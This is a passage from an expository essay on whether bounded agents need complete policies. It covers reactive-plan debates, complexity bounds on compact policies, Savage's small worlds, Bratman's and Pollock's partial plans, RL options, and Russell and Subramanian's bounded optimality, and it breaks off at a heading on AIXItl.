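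Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, answered the defence of caches by distinguishing pure reactive plans, which give an action in every situation, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. An agent with a caching plan needs another way to act when the cache has no entry, most obviously a planner. In his original article, Ginsberg had already accepted that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely contingency, and even for "the vaguely likely ones". He had also accepted that agents could manage without a planner in activities like walking, where responding quickly matters more than improving the response by thinking.

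By this point, much of the disagreement was about how many responses to store. Ginsberg favoured a partial policy backed up by planning, though he defended it as sound engineering rather than as a theory of rational agency. Schoppers was right about some tasks, since his blocks-world plans show that a complete policy can be compact if a few rules cover every object.

### Does the count also rule out planners?

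A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so Ginsberg asked whether his argument proved that planning was impossible too. He thought it didn't, because people seem to solve planning problems by working out what to do, and a program might be able to copy their methods. He admitted that this argument was delicate. It relies on the environment being predictable, and Chapman replied that the same predictability could also make a policy compact.

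Counting programs instead of circuits supports Chapman. There are only 2^b different programs of b bits, so most plans for 30 binary sensors need a program of about 2^30 bits, or 134 megabytes, however long it runs. The same limit applies to a planner, whose program and description of the world must together be that large. For arbitrary functions, a planner is therefore not significantly smaller than a lookup table.

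The count therefore cannot justify Ginsberg's preference for planning. Justifying it would require tasks in which the world has a short description but no small circuit quickly gives a good action in every state. Such tasks seem to exist, although the proofs depend on unproven assumptions about computation.

### Simple worlds with no small, fast policy

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, studied planning problems in which a state is a list of true-or-false facts and each action has conditions and effects. They required a universal plan to reach the goal eventually from every state where this is possible. They also required that the plan's size, its working memory and the time it takes to choose an action grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem's description. They proved that some families of problems have no such plans unless the polynomial hierarchy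 collapses to its second level.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, the higher levels would contain no problems that aren't already in the second. Most complexity theorists think this collapse does not happen, but nobody has proved it.

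The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables in a formula can each be made true or false so that every clause, such as "x or not-y or z", is satisfied. With n variables, there are at most (2n)³, or 8n³, possible clauses. In the planning problem, the agent can set each variable to true or false only once, and can tick off a clause after giving one of its variables a value that satisfies it. The clauses that are not in the formula start out ticked, and the goal is to have every possible clause ticked.

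Each formula therefore corresponds to a different starting state of the same problem, and the agent can reach the goal from that state only if the formula has a solution. For formulas with n variables, the agent never needs more than 8n³ + 2n moves, which is 8,020 when n is 10. If a small, fast universal plan existed for every n, one could test a formula by setting up its starting state, following the plan, and seeing whether it reached the goal. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so these plans would give polynomial-size circuits for every problem in NP. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had proved that circuits of that size would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

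Each action in this world has at most two conditions, and no action makes a true fact false, so nothing in the world is arbitrary. The theorem also applies however the designer obtains the plan, so unlimited preparation time would not help. Jonsson and Bäckström add that Schoppers's variables cannot change the result. They also report that Bart Selman briefly studied universal plans with internal memory and got discouraging results, which weakens Chapman's second reply.

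The difficulty disappears if the plan only has to be small or only has to be fast. A complete table is enormous, but an agent can find any entry quickly if it arranges the table as a decision tree. Alternatively, a fixed program can search for a shortest route to the goal at every step and output the first action. This program is small and needs only polynomial memory, an advantage for planning that the counting argument could not establish, but it may take exponentially long to choose each action.

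The search has to find a *shortest* route because the agent replans after every step. Suppose the goal is to switch on a lamp, and there is also an unrelated fan. A planner that doesn't look for the shortest route might plan to turn the fan off and then switch on the lamp if the fan is running, or to turn the fan on and then switch on the lamp if it is not. Either plan would work if the agent carried it out in full. But an agent that takes only the first step of each plan before replanning will keep turning the fan on and off, and never switch on the lamp.

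If a shortest route is easy to find, as it is in the open grid, this method gives a small, fast and complete policy. In the blocks world, finding some way to stack the blocks is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. Selman proved that for some blocks-world goal, no small, fast universal plan always produces a shortest sequence, assuming that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in NP. Blockhead avoids this difficulty because its solutions need not be the shortest. For example, it may dig out a buried "e" when another "e" is already clear.

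Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem also depends heavily on requiring a complete plan, one that works for every formula. An agent that will face only one formula needs only one sequence of moves, at most 8,020 for ten variables, though finding it may be hard. But a single sequence would be of little use in Schoppers's original setting, where the baby can put the agent in a state it did not expect.

In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström found a restricted class of problems that has small, fast universal plans if the agent can choose at random and completeness is defined to allow for this. Ordinary planning is still as hard for this class as for unrestricted problems. In their experiments, a planner based on this idea was faster than a standard one in some cases and slower in others, and no single feature of a problem reliably predicted the planner's performance.

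A related result applies directly to Markov decision processes and concerns whether a compact description of the world guarantees a compact policy. Researchers call a process factored if its state consists of several variables and each variable's next value depends on only a few others. The grid with ten doors is factored. It has 102,400 states, but its rules fit in a few lines because each door's next position depends on very little.

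In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) constructed a family of factored processes with simple rewards whose optimal policies and value functions have no compact form. Earlier results had shown that good policies were hard to compute from a description of the process, but had left open whether small ones existed. The proof assumes that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no polynomial-size circuits (PSPACE is not contained in P/poly).

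Accepting a lower return does not help much either. Allender and colleagues note that the result also covers policies that earn only a small fraction of the best return, as long as that fraction shrinks no faster than polynomially. The result is therefore much harder to avoid than Selman's theorem, which Blockhead could avoid by taking a few extra moves.

### What neural networks change

Modern agents often represent their policies as neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers describing the state and uses a fixed number of adjustable weights to compute an action or a probability for each action. The designer chooses the network's size without listing any states, and the network gives an output for every input of the right form. The policy is therefore automatically complete in the behavioural sense, but its output may be poor in states unlike those in training, as TD-Gammon's moves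 can be.

Ginsberg's count also applies to neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10^10 bits to set, so it can represent at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) policies. There are more possible policies than this for deciding whether to act based on just 34 binary inputs, and a black-and-white image of six by six pixels has 36. Networks can handle much larger images only because the functions they have to learn are highly structured, and experience has supported Chapman on this point.

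The later theorems still apply, because a network of polynomial size that computes its output in polynomial time is a small, fast policy. If the complexity assumptions are true, no such networks can succeed on every problem in the families that Jonsson and Bäckström or Allender and colleagues describe, however long anyone trains them. But the theorems are about how size grows across a family of problems, and about the hardest cases in it. They do not show how large a network has to be for chess on an ordinary board, or whether the cases that come up in practice are hard. A designer can also let the network run for more steps or use it to guide a search, trading some speed for a smaller policy.

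Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) proved in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that, in a broad class of Markov decision processes, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can represent the transitions and rewards, but constant-depth circuits for the optimal action values must be exponentially large. Depth is the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven complexity assumption, but it leaves open whether a deeper circuit could represent the values compactly. A neural network with a fixed number of layers resembles a constant-depth circuit, although its units can usually do more than a logic gate.

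An agent may be unable to learn a good complete policy from a reasonable amount of experience, even when that policy would easily fit in its memory. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* proves lower bounds on the experience an agent needs, showing that a good representation of the values, the world or the policy is not enough by itself to make learning efficient.

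## The view that bounded agents act on partial plans

Ginsberg's count was an argument about storage, and a compact enough encoding would answer it. Even so, some decision theorists and philosophers think a bounded agent should not try to choose a complete policy. They think it should settle some things now and work out the rest when it has to.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known axioms for choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means thinking through what might happen, and what you would do about it, before you act. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving such questions until they arise. Savage's theory formalises the first proverb. The agent lists the possible states of the world, assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome,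 and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An act can include later decisions, such as going indoors if it rains, so it can be a whole policy.

Savage then took the proverb to its extreme. Someone who always looked before leaping would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail, and choose one now, leaving her no decisions to make later. Savage thought this absurd because nobody could do anything remotely like it. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an article by his son, quotes his remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" even to plan a picnic or play chess this way.

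He therefore confined the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. Formally, each state of a small world groups together many states of the full world, and each outcome has results that are still uncertain. "A picnic in dry weather" may count as an outcome, and the agent has to summarise it in one number even though it leaves open who comes, where they sit and what they do afterwards.

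The number can easily be wrong. Suppose a family values a dry picnic at 10, a wet one at −5 and an afternoon at home at 4, and expects dry weather with probability 0.7. The picnic is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5, so they go. But good weather brings crowds. If the park is full on half of all dry days and a picnic in a full park is worth 2, a dry picnic is worth 6 on average. That lowers the value of the picnic to 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5, or 2.7, which is less than 4, so the family should stay at home.

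They could discover this only by thinking about crowds, which their small world left out. Adding crowds makes the small world bigger, but it may still leave out something else that matters. Savage had no general test for whether a small world was good enough, and thought choosing one was a matter of judgement and experience.

*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives another reason for the restriction. Savage's axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with each other, so the agent must get its probabilities elsewhere. On Binmore's reading, it starts from gut feelings, works out what it would believe after each thing it might learn, and adjusts the feelings until nothing conflicts. The theory applies only once this work is finished. In a large world the agent can't finish it, so it examines likely events closely and unlikely ones hardly at all.

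Binmore thinks that if one of the neglected events happens, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, the agent would be foolish not to reconsider, and may reasonably reach beliefs that do not follow from its old ones by Bayes' rule. This also weakens the case for following a complete policy in unlikely states. The policy may have an entry for the event, but if the agent barely thought about that entry when choosing the policy, it has little reason to prefer the entry to a fresh decision.

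### Plans that guide later thinking

Savage explained why people cannot choose whole policies, but not how they manage without them. The philosopher Michael Bratman offered an account of how they do so in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treated an intention as a commitment that affects later reasoning as well as later action. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops considering whether to go and works out how to get there. She can also ignore invitations that clash with the meeting.

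Plans of this kind are partial. A lecturer may plan her morning and her trip to collect her child from school, but leave the hour in between open. She may also decide to buy a book before choosing a route to the shop or a way to pay. Her plan therefore has layers, with ends at the top and means below them that she fills in later.

Leaving the means open can prevent conflicts as well as save effort. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy a book, because she could use a card. The philosopher John Pollock (not Bratman's co-author Martha Pollack) makes the same point about timing in *Planning Agents*. Someone who intends to do a job "this afternoon" can fit new plans around it more easily than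 someone who has fixed the minute. Some details are also unavailable at first. A traveller can decide to fly to Los Angeles, and build other plans around the trip, before she knows when the flights leave.

Bratman also thought that plans should resist reconsideration. If an agent reconsiders its plan at every step, the plan doesn't reduce the number of options the agent has to think about. But an agent that never reconsiders will persist with plans that new information has made pointless, so agents need some way to decide when to reconsider.

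### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned this account into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a library of recipes, which are known ways of achieving particular effects.

Suppose the agent intends to read a certain book today but has no copy. A component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the plan, such as borrowing the book from a library or buying it from a shop. It can do this at any time, but it must do so once the plan is in danger of failing for lack of detail. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options that do not come from any existing plan. For example, if the agent learns of a free concert, the analyser may propose going.

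A compatibility filter then checks each proposal against the plans the agent has already adopted. If the concert is at the same time as a meeting, the filter normally removes it. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options against each other and produces a new intention. The agent adds this intention to its plans, where it helps to filter later proposals.

A filter override runs alongside the compatibility filter and lists conditions under which an incompatible option deserves attention anyway. If the concert meets one of these conditions, the agent deliberates between the concert and the meeting, and it may well keep to the meeting.

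The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. One suggestion is to check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a program can often do quickly. A fast filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan, or block one that does not.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank screen by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along. What she finds on arrival varies:

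| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | She turns it up, which saves far more than the thinking cost |
| She could repair the old tube, which is slightly better | Yes | She repairs it, but the gain is smaller than the cost of thinking |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | Yes | She keeps to her plan and has wasted the time |
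| A spare tube, worse than hers | No | She loses nothing |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers, and easy to compare | No | She misses a small gain that was worth the thought |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers, but slow to compare | No | She is right to carry on, because comparing would delay important work |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube, though she would have chosen the other one if she had thought about it. Her choice is a mistake when compared with an optimal policy defined over the states of the equipment, but it is the best she could have done when the time needed to think is also counted.

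No setting of the override avoids all the bad cases. If Rosie reconsiders less often, she wastes less time but misses more improvements. The right balance depends on her work. If tubes are expensive, she should probably reconsider whenever she sees an alternative to replacing one, even though some of this thinking will be wasted. If one tube is much like another, she should ignore the spares.

The 1988 design doesn't specify which conditions belong in the override. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that later proposals, when they are detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or require too much computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect, provided the agent can judge that respect with almost no computation. Rosie, for example, could compare the prices of the repairs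 without working out which is better overall.

Cariani also explains that an override can only roughly predict the result of deliberation, because if a quick override always predicted it correctly, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who tested such mechanisms in a simulated world called Tileworld, themselves pointed out that an agent doesn't need a filter if deliberation is quick. So the case for stable plans is only as strong as the claim that deliberation is slow, which may be false for a narrow task on a fast computer.

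### Pollock's case against optimal plans

The 1988 architecture includes no method for comparing the options that survive the filter. Pollock argued in *Against Optimality* that the obvious method, comparing them by expected value, does not work for partial plans.

He began with a problem about single actions. An agent has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. Suppose the gold is worth 10 on delivery, the silver is worth 6, and each trip costs 2. Taking both loads together also risks damage to the springs, with an expected cost of 3. The values are then

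gold alone: 10 − 2 = 8

silver alone: 6 − 2 = 4

both on one trip: 16 − 2 − 3 = 11

both on separate trips: 16 − 4 = 12

An agent that picks the best single trip overloads the truck. It can get 12 only if it evaluates the two separate trips together, as a plan.

However, an agent can always extend a plan. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering to the first is worth more. Delivering to the second and then recharging the battery may be worth more than delivering to the first alone. But delivering to the first and then recharging is worth even more, and adding another useful errand raises the value again. If the robot may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher value, it will never adopt one. Forbidding it to combine unrelated errands would not help, because the best plan for the truck is such a combination.

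One way to avoid this problem is to consider only plans that cover everything the agent will ever do, since nobody can add an errand to those. Pollock called them universal plans and objected, much as Ginsberg had, that there are too many situations for any real agent to find such a plan. For example, 300 yes-or-no properties give about 10^90 situations. He accepted that a few general rules might cover many situations, and that a simple mail-delivery robot might manage with a universal plan, but he thought it preposterous to expect such rules to be enough for something like a planetary rover. He offered no proof, and the theorems about compact policies support him only for certain families of worlds.

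Pollock's best example is a puzzle with 300 numbered blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the agent earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The agent has 300 chances to press a button, and between presses it can pay $1 to see which blocks remain. There are more than 10^744 possible states of the agent's knowledge, so nobody could write down an action for each. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look.

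They were right, which is easy to check. The first press of a button succeeds with probability 0.55 and so earns $53 on average, after subtracting its cost. If a block survives one press, it must be greasy, and pressing again earns only $8. With exactly 300 presses available, every repeat would take the place of a first press. We can therefore rule out every alternative without working out what to do in the states those alternatives lead to.

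Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, also raised a logical objection to complete policies. He claimed that comparing them requires a planning horizon, a time beyond which the agent ignores what happens, and that any choice of horizon is arbitrary. But no horizon is needed if rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1, because the discounted return is then finite even over an endless future. Pollock could reply that the choice of γ is just as arbitrary, but that choice is about what the agent should value, and an agent with partial plans has to make it too.

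He proposed that an agent should merge all its adopted plans into a master plan and judge any change by its effect on the value of the whole. For example, thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan of 300 steps, with no instructions for situations that none of the thirty plans mention. Even so, calculating its value directly could be very hard, so the agent assumes that its plans do not affect each other until it finds that they do. This lets it add up their separate values and re-evaluate together only those that interact.

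This procedure can get stuck. Suppose the master plan is to carry the gold and silver on one trip, which is worth 11. Replacing that trip with one for the gold alone lowers the value to 8, and replacing it with one for the silver alone lowers it to 4. The agent improves the plan only if it replaces the joint trip with both separate trips at once. Pollock recognised that agents sometimes have to change plans in groups, but 300 small plans can form 2^300 groups, so an agent cannot try them all. He did not promise that the agent would find the best master plan. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) describes decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target.

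### Possibilities the agent has not conceived

An agent may lack the concepts it needs to form a complete policy, as well as the computation. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes a large world as one in which an agent doesn't know or anticipate everything that might be relevant. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. It differs from thinking an event unlikely because an unaware agent hasn't given the event any probability, not even zero.

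Pollock imagines a rover that discovers, while exploring a planet, that sand of a certain colour is loose and powdery and tends to trap its wheels. Suppose that until then the rover had sorted the ground only into rock and sand, and its policy was to drive across both. The rover already had a response to powdery sand, which was to drive across it, but neither the rover nor its designer had considered that response.

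The designer could add a rule to stop whenever something unforeseen happens. This helps if the rover can detect that something is unforeseen, but powdery sand may look like any other sand until the wheels sink. The rule also makes the rover stop for every surprise it detects, even when it should drive away quickly.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a way to revise probabilities after such a discovery in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). The agent makes room for the new possibility but keeps the ratios between the old ones. For example, the rover might have attributed its wheel slips to slopes with probability 0.6 and to ice with probability 0.4. If it now gives powdery sand 0.5, it should lower the others to 0.3 and 0.2. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021),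 argue that rationality does not always require keeping the ratios. For instance, thinking about loose sand might remind an agent that the ground is very dry, which makes ice less likely relative to slopes.

A defender of complete policies can answer that the rover's camera has a fixed set of possible images, so a policy over sequences of images covers powdery sand even if no one has the concept. Such a policy does specify how the rover behaves on powdery sand, but that doesn't help much with choosing the policy. The agent has to predict what each action will lead to, and a model without powdery sand will predict that the rover will keep driving.

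### Options as partial policies

Reinforcement learning has its own version of a partial plan, called an option. Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of an initiation set of states where the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. If the option can continue only in states in its initiation set, its policy needs to cover only those states.

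In the open ten-by-ten grid, one option could be to go right along the bottom row until reaching the last column. Its initiation set is the first nine cells of that row, so its policy has nine entries instead of 100. If an option starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(k−1)Rₖ + γ^k V(s′)

From the starting corner, this option takes nine moves, earns nothing, and ends at a corner nine moves from the goal. With γ = 0.9, the best value at that corner is 0.9^8, or 0.430. The option is worth 0.9^9 × 0.430, or 0.167, which equals the best return from the start. The calculation uses the value of the corner where the option ends, but not the moves the agent will make from there.

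In the standard theory, a policy over options selects an option for every state, so the agent as a whole still has a complete policy. Options also lack the stability that Bratman wanted. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent does at least as well if it abandons an option whenever another has a higher value at that point. But their theorem doesn't count the time the comparison takes. Rosie, who has to use working time for each comparison, can do worse by making it.

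### Valuing an unfinished plan

The value V(s′) suggests how an agent can judge a plan before finishing it. Suppose a driver can take a road that always gets her there in 60 minutes, or one that takes 40 minutes but is closed with probability 0.25. She will find out only when she reaches the closure, and she has not planned a detour. From experience, she expects that finding and driving one would add about 50 minutes. The expected time on the faster road is then

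40 + 0.25 × 50 = 52.5 minutes

so she should take it. If the detour adds x minutes, the faster road is better as long as 40 + 0.25x is less than 60, which means x must be below 80. The driver does not need to know which turns she would take, or even whether the detour would add 45 minutes or 55. She needs only to be fairly confident that the average is under 80.

The estimate has to reflect the detour she would find herself. Suppose the best detour adds 30 minutes, but she tends to get lost and would probably add 90. Her expected time is then 62.5 minutes, rather than the 47.5 she would expect with the best detour, so she should take the slower road. The Bellman optimality equation assumes the best possible continuation from every state. An agent that will plan imperfectly later can therefore make a bad choice now if it relies on the values that satisfy this equation, even when it has them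 exactly right.

An unfinished plan can also be more reliable than any of its detailed versions. Pollock notes that someone can be more confident of driving across town somehow than of doing so by a particular route. If there are three routes, each closed with probability 0.25 independently of the others, a plan to take one specific route fails a quarter of the time, while a plan to take whichever is open fails one time in 64. This extra reliability depends on the driver's ability to replan, because she has to find an open route when she needs it.

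### Whether a partial plan is a complete policy in disguise

If the driver has a procedure for finding a detour, her plan and that procedure together determine what she will do at a closed road. The same is true of Rosie, because her plans, filter, override and deliberation all belong to one program, and any program on a given machine has an agent function. So an agent that acts on partial plans still seems to have a complete policy, even though the plans don't spell it out.

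As a claim about behaviour, this is correct, even for agents that revise their plans, because a policy over histories already includes the revisions.

The better reply is that an agent plans, evaluates and revises by working on the parts of its plan. Suppose an agent is on its way to buy a book when it learns that the shop has closed. It can keep its intention to read the book, drop its intention to buy one, and look for a library. To do this, it has to know what each step was for. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock uses causal links to connect each step to the goal it serves, which helps the agent repair a plan when a step fails. A table of actions would also contain the trip to the library, but it would not record that this trip replaced the one to the shop.

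The parts also matter when the agent chooses. To compare complete policies before she leaves, the driver would have to work out which detour she would take, which is the work she wants to postpone. The 50-minute estimate lets her choose a road without doing that work. A complete policy describes her journey, but she never compared that policy with another.

She could still be said to have chosen a complete policy under a short description, "take the faster road and find a detour if necessary", since that description picks out exactly one policy given her procedure for finding detours. The quality of the policy then depends on the procedure, including how long it takes. If she needs an hour at the roadside to find the best detour, which adds 30 minutes of driving, she loses 90 minutes in all. A cruder method that immediately finds a detour adding 50 minutes would get her there sooner.

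## The view that the best program for a given machine is the standard

When the driver weighs a slow search for the best detour against a quick search for a tolerable one, she is comparing procedures, including the time each takes. Russell and Subramanian built a general standard on such comparisons, called bounded optimality. An agent meets it if no other program that its machine can run would do better, given that computing takes time. Russell and Subramanian arrived at this standard after rejecting three other ideas of what makes an agent rational.

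### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed, and it chooses without delay. Since computing the choice takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking, however long that takes. Programs can meet this standard, but a chess program would meet it even if it took 10^50 times too long to choose a move. Russell and Subramanian thought that much of artificial intelligence consisted of writing calculatively rational programs and then trying to speed them up. They suspected that such programs are poor starting points for designing fast ones.

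An obvious remedy is to let the agent control its own thinking, which researchers call metareasoning. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) gives the example of a chess player who decides whether an opening move is worth thinking about, rather than which opening move to make. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian interpreted this as a requirement on each separate decision, which they called metalevel rationality. Before acting, the agent must carry out the available computations that lead to the best result.

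Suppose a chess program has time to examine 1,000 positions before each move. To be metalevel rational, it has to examine the 1,000 that would lead it to the best move. Working out which positions those are may take far more search than choosing a move in the ordinary way. The program could add another level of reasoning to decide how long to spend selecting positions, but that level also takes time, so the same problem arises. Designers usually stop this regress of metareasoning with a simple rule, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to look. Such rules often work well, but metalevel rationality gives no reason to prefer one to another, because an agent that follows any of them will sometimes examine the wrong positions.

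Bounded optimality avoids the regress by applying the requirement once, to the program as a whole. The program can include any amount of metareasoning, and the time this takes already affects its results. A crude rule for selecting positions is justified if no program with a more careful rule does better on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian noted that the two standards coincide if the designer is building an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

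### Feasible functions and the definition

Write Agent(l, M) for the agent function that program l produces on machine M. The set of feasible functions is

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

In tournament chess, an exhaustive search would eventually find the best move, but a program running it on an ordinary computer would lose on time. A fast enough machine could finish the search in time, so whether a function is feasible depends on the machine.

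To compare programs, let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in environment E. A designer who is unsure of the environment gives each possible one a probability p(E) and takes the average:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

A program is bounded-optimal if it maximises this average over all the programs M can run. A perfectly rational agent maximises the same average over all agent functions, feasible or not.

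A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a personal computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of these has the highest expected chess score against a given population of grandmasters, although nobody knows which.

### Three procedures under time pressure

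Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program exactly in a simpler setting, a machine that sorts mail. The machine must read each letter's address and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on that procedure's answer. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine acts on the answer from the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

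Suppose there is a quick procedure with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, a medium one with quality 0.5 that takes 5, and a slow one with quality 0.7 that takes 7. The value of a program depends on the kind of time pressure:

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 per second | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
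| Medium only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a deadline at 6 seconds, the slow procedure doesn't finish in time, so the medium one is best. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts 0.05 from the score, the slow procedure scores 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 and is best.

With the random deadline, running all three in order gives an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7. The slow procedure would finish after 14 seconds, when the deadline has always passed. The value is therefore

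0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

because the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time and after 7 seconds three times in ten. The slow procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

The medium procedure alone is also worth 0.25. Running the quick procedure first provides an early answer but delays the better one by 2 seconds, and with these numbers the gain and the loss cancel. If the quick procedure took 1 second, running it before the medium one would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.30, which is more than any single procedure would be worth.

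Russell and Subramanian proved that a single procedure is enough when the deadline is known or the penalty for delay is fixed, so a sequence of procedures can do better only when the deadline is uncertain. They then simulated a mail sorter that could use any of 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones read more accurately. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence scored about 7 per cent more per second than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

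### What the best program does in unlikely situations

A bounded-optimal program has a complete agent function, like any other program, but its score is an average over what happens when it runs, so its output in a state it never reaches doesn't affect the score. Bad moves in positions that never occur would therefore not lower TD-Gammon's score, and correcting them would make the program worse if the correction used memory needed for other positions. Under reinforcement learning's usual definition of an optimal policy, every one of those moves would be a fault.

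The best program can also act badly in situations that do occur. Suppose a tiny machine has room for a program that always presses the left button or one that always presses the right, but not for one that checks a light first. Pressing left earns a reward of 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green, and pressing right does the reverse. If the light is red nine times out of ten, the bounded-optimal program always presses left and earns 0.9 on average. When the light is green, it earns nothing, although the machine could have run the program that always presses right and earned 1.

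An agent without such limits could improve by keeping its behaviour for red lights and replacing its behaviour for green ones. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls this splicing. It reports that if a limited class of agents includes every splice of its members, an agent that is optimal within the class stays optimal as events unfold, much as in Bellman's principle. The tiny machine's class does not include the spliced program, because that program would have to tell red from green. So one cannot generally find a bounded-optimal program by finding the best behaviour for each situation and combining the results, as the Bellman equation does for policies.

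### Loosening the tie to one machine

Bounded optimality in this strict form is fragile. A little more memory may change which program is best, and so may a coding trick that saves a millisecond. When computer scientists compare ordinary algorithms, they avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian adapted the idea. They assumed that each environment has a size n, and took V*(l, M, n) to be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of size n. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

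V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀. Here kM is the same machine running k times faster or, in another version of the definition, with k times the memory. A program that falls short only because its code is three times too slow therefore still qualifies. For ordinary problems, where all that matters is getting the right answer quickly, the programs that qualify are exactly those whose worst-case running time is the lowest possible up to a constant factor.

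This looser standard also lets one program serve under many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. With the three mail-sorting procedures, the combined program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, then runs the quick procedure twice, then the slow one. On the original machine, its value with the random deadline is only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times faster, the slow procedure finishes after 2.75 seconds and the value rises to about 0.55.

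A factor of four is always enough to match a program designed for a particular deadline. If that program needs t seconds, the first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4t. The combined program can stop when it receives a signal that the deadline has arrived, but if a result loses value with time, the designer has to supply a target quality. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, Herbert Simon's term for the point at which a decision-maker accepts a solution as good enough.

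Another way to depend less on one machine is to compare systems at many budgets. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a system's grasp as its performance across budgets of computational work, with the amount of outside information fixed. One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every level of performance the other can reach, with no more work. This comparison doesn't require choosing a particular budget, but often neither system dominates. In the mail example, the medium procedure gives an answer sooner and the slow one gives a better answer, so neither dominates the other. To choose between them, the designer still has to know how much time is likely to be available.

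The asymptotic definition always ranks a program that qualifies above one that doesn't, but it puts no limit on k. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with a program that qualifies unless k were enormous.

### AIXItl

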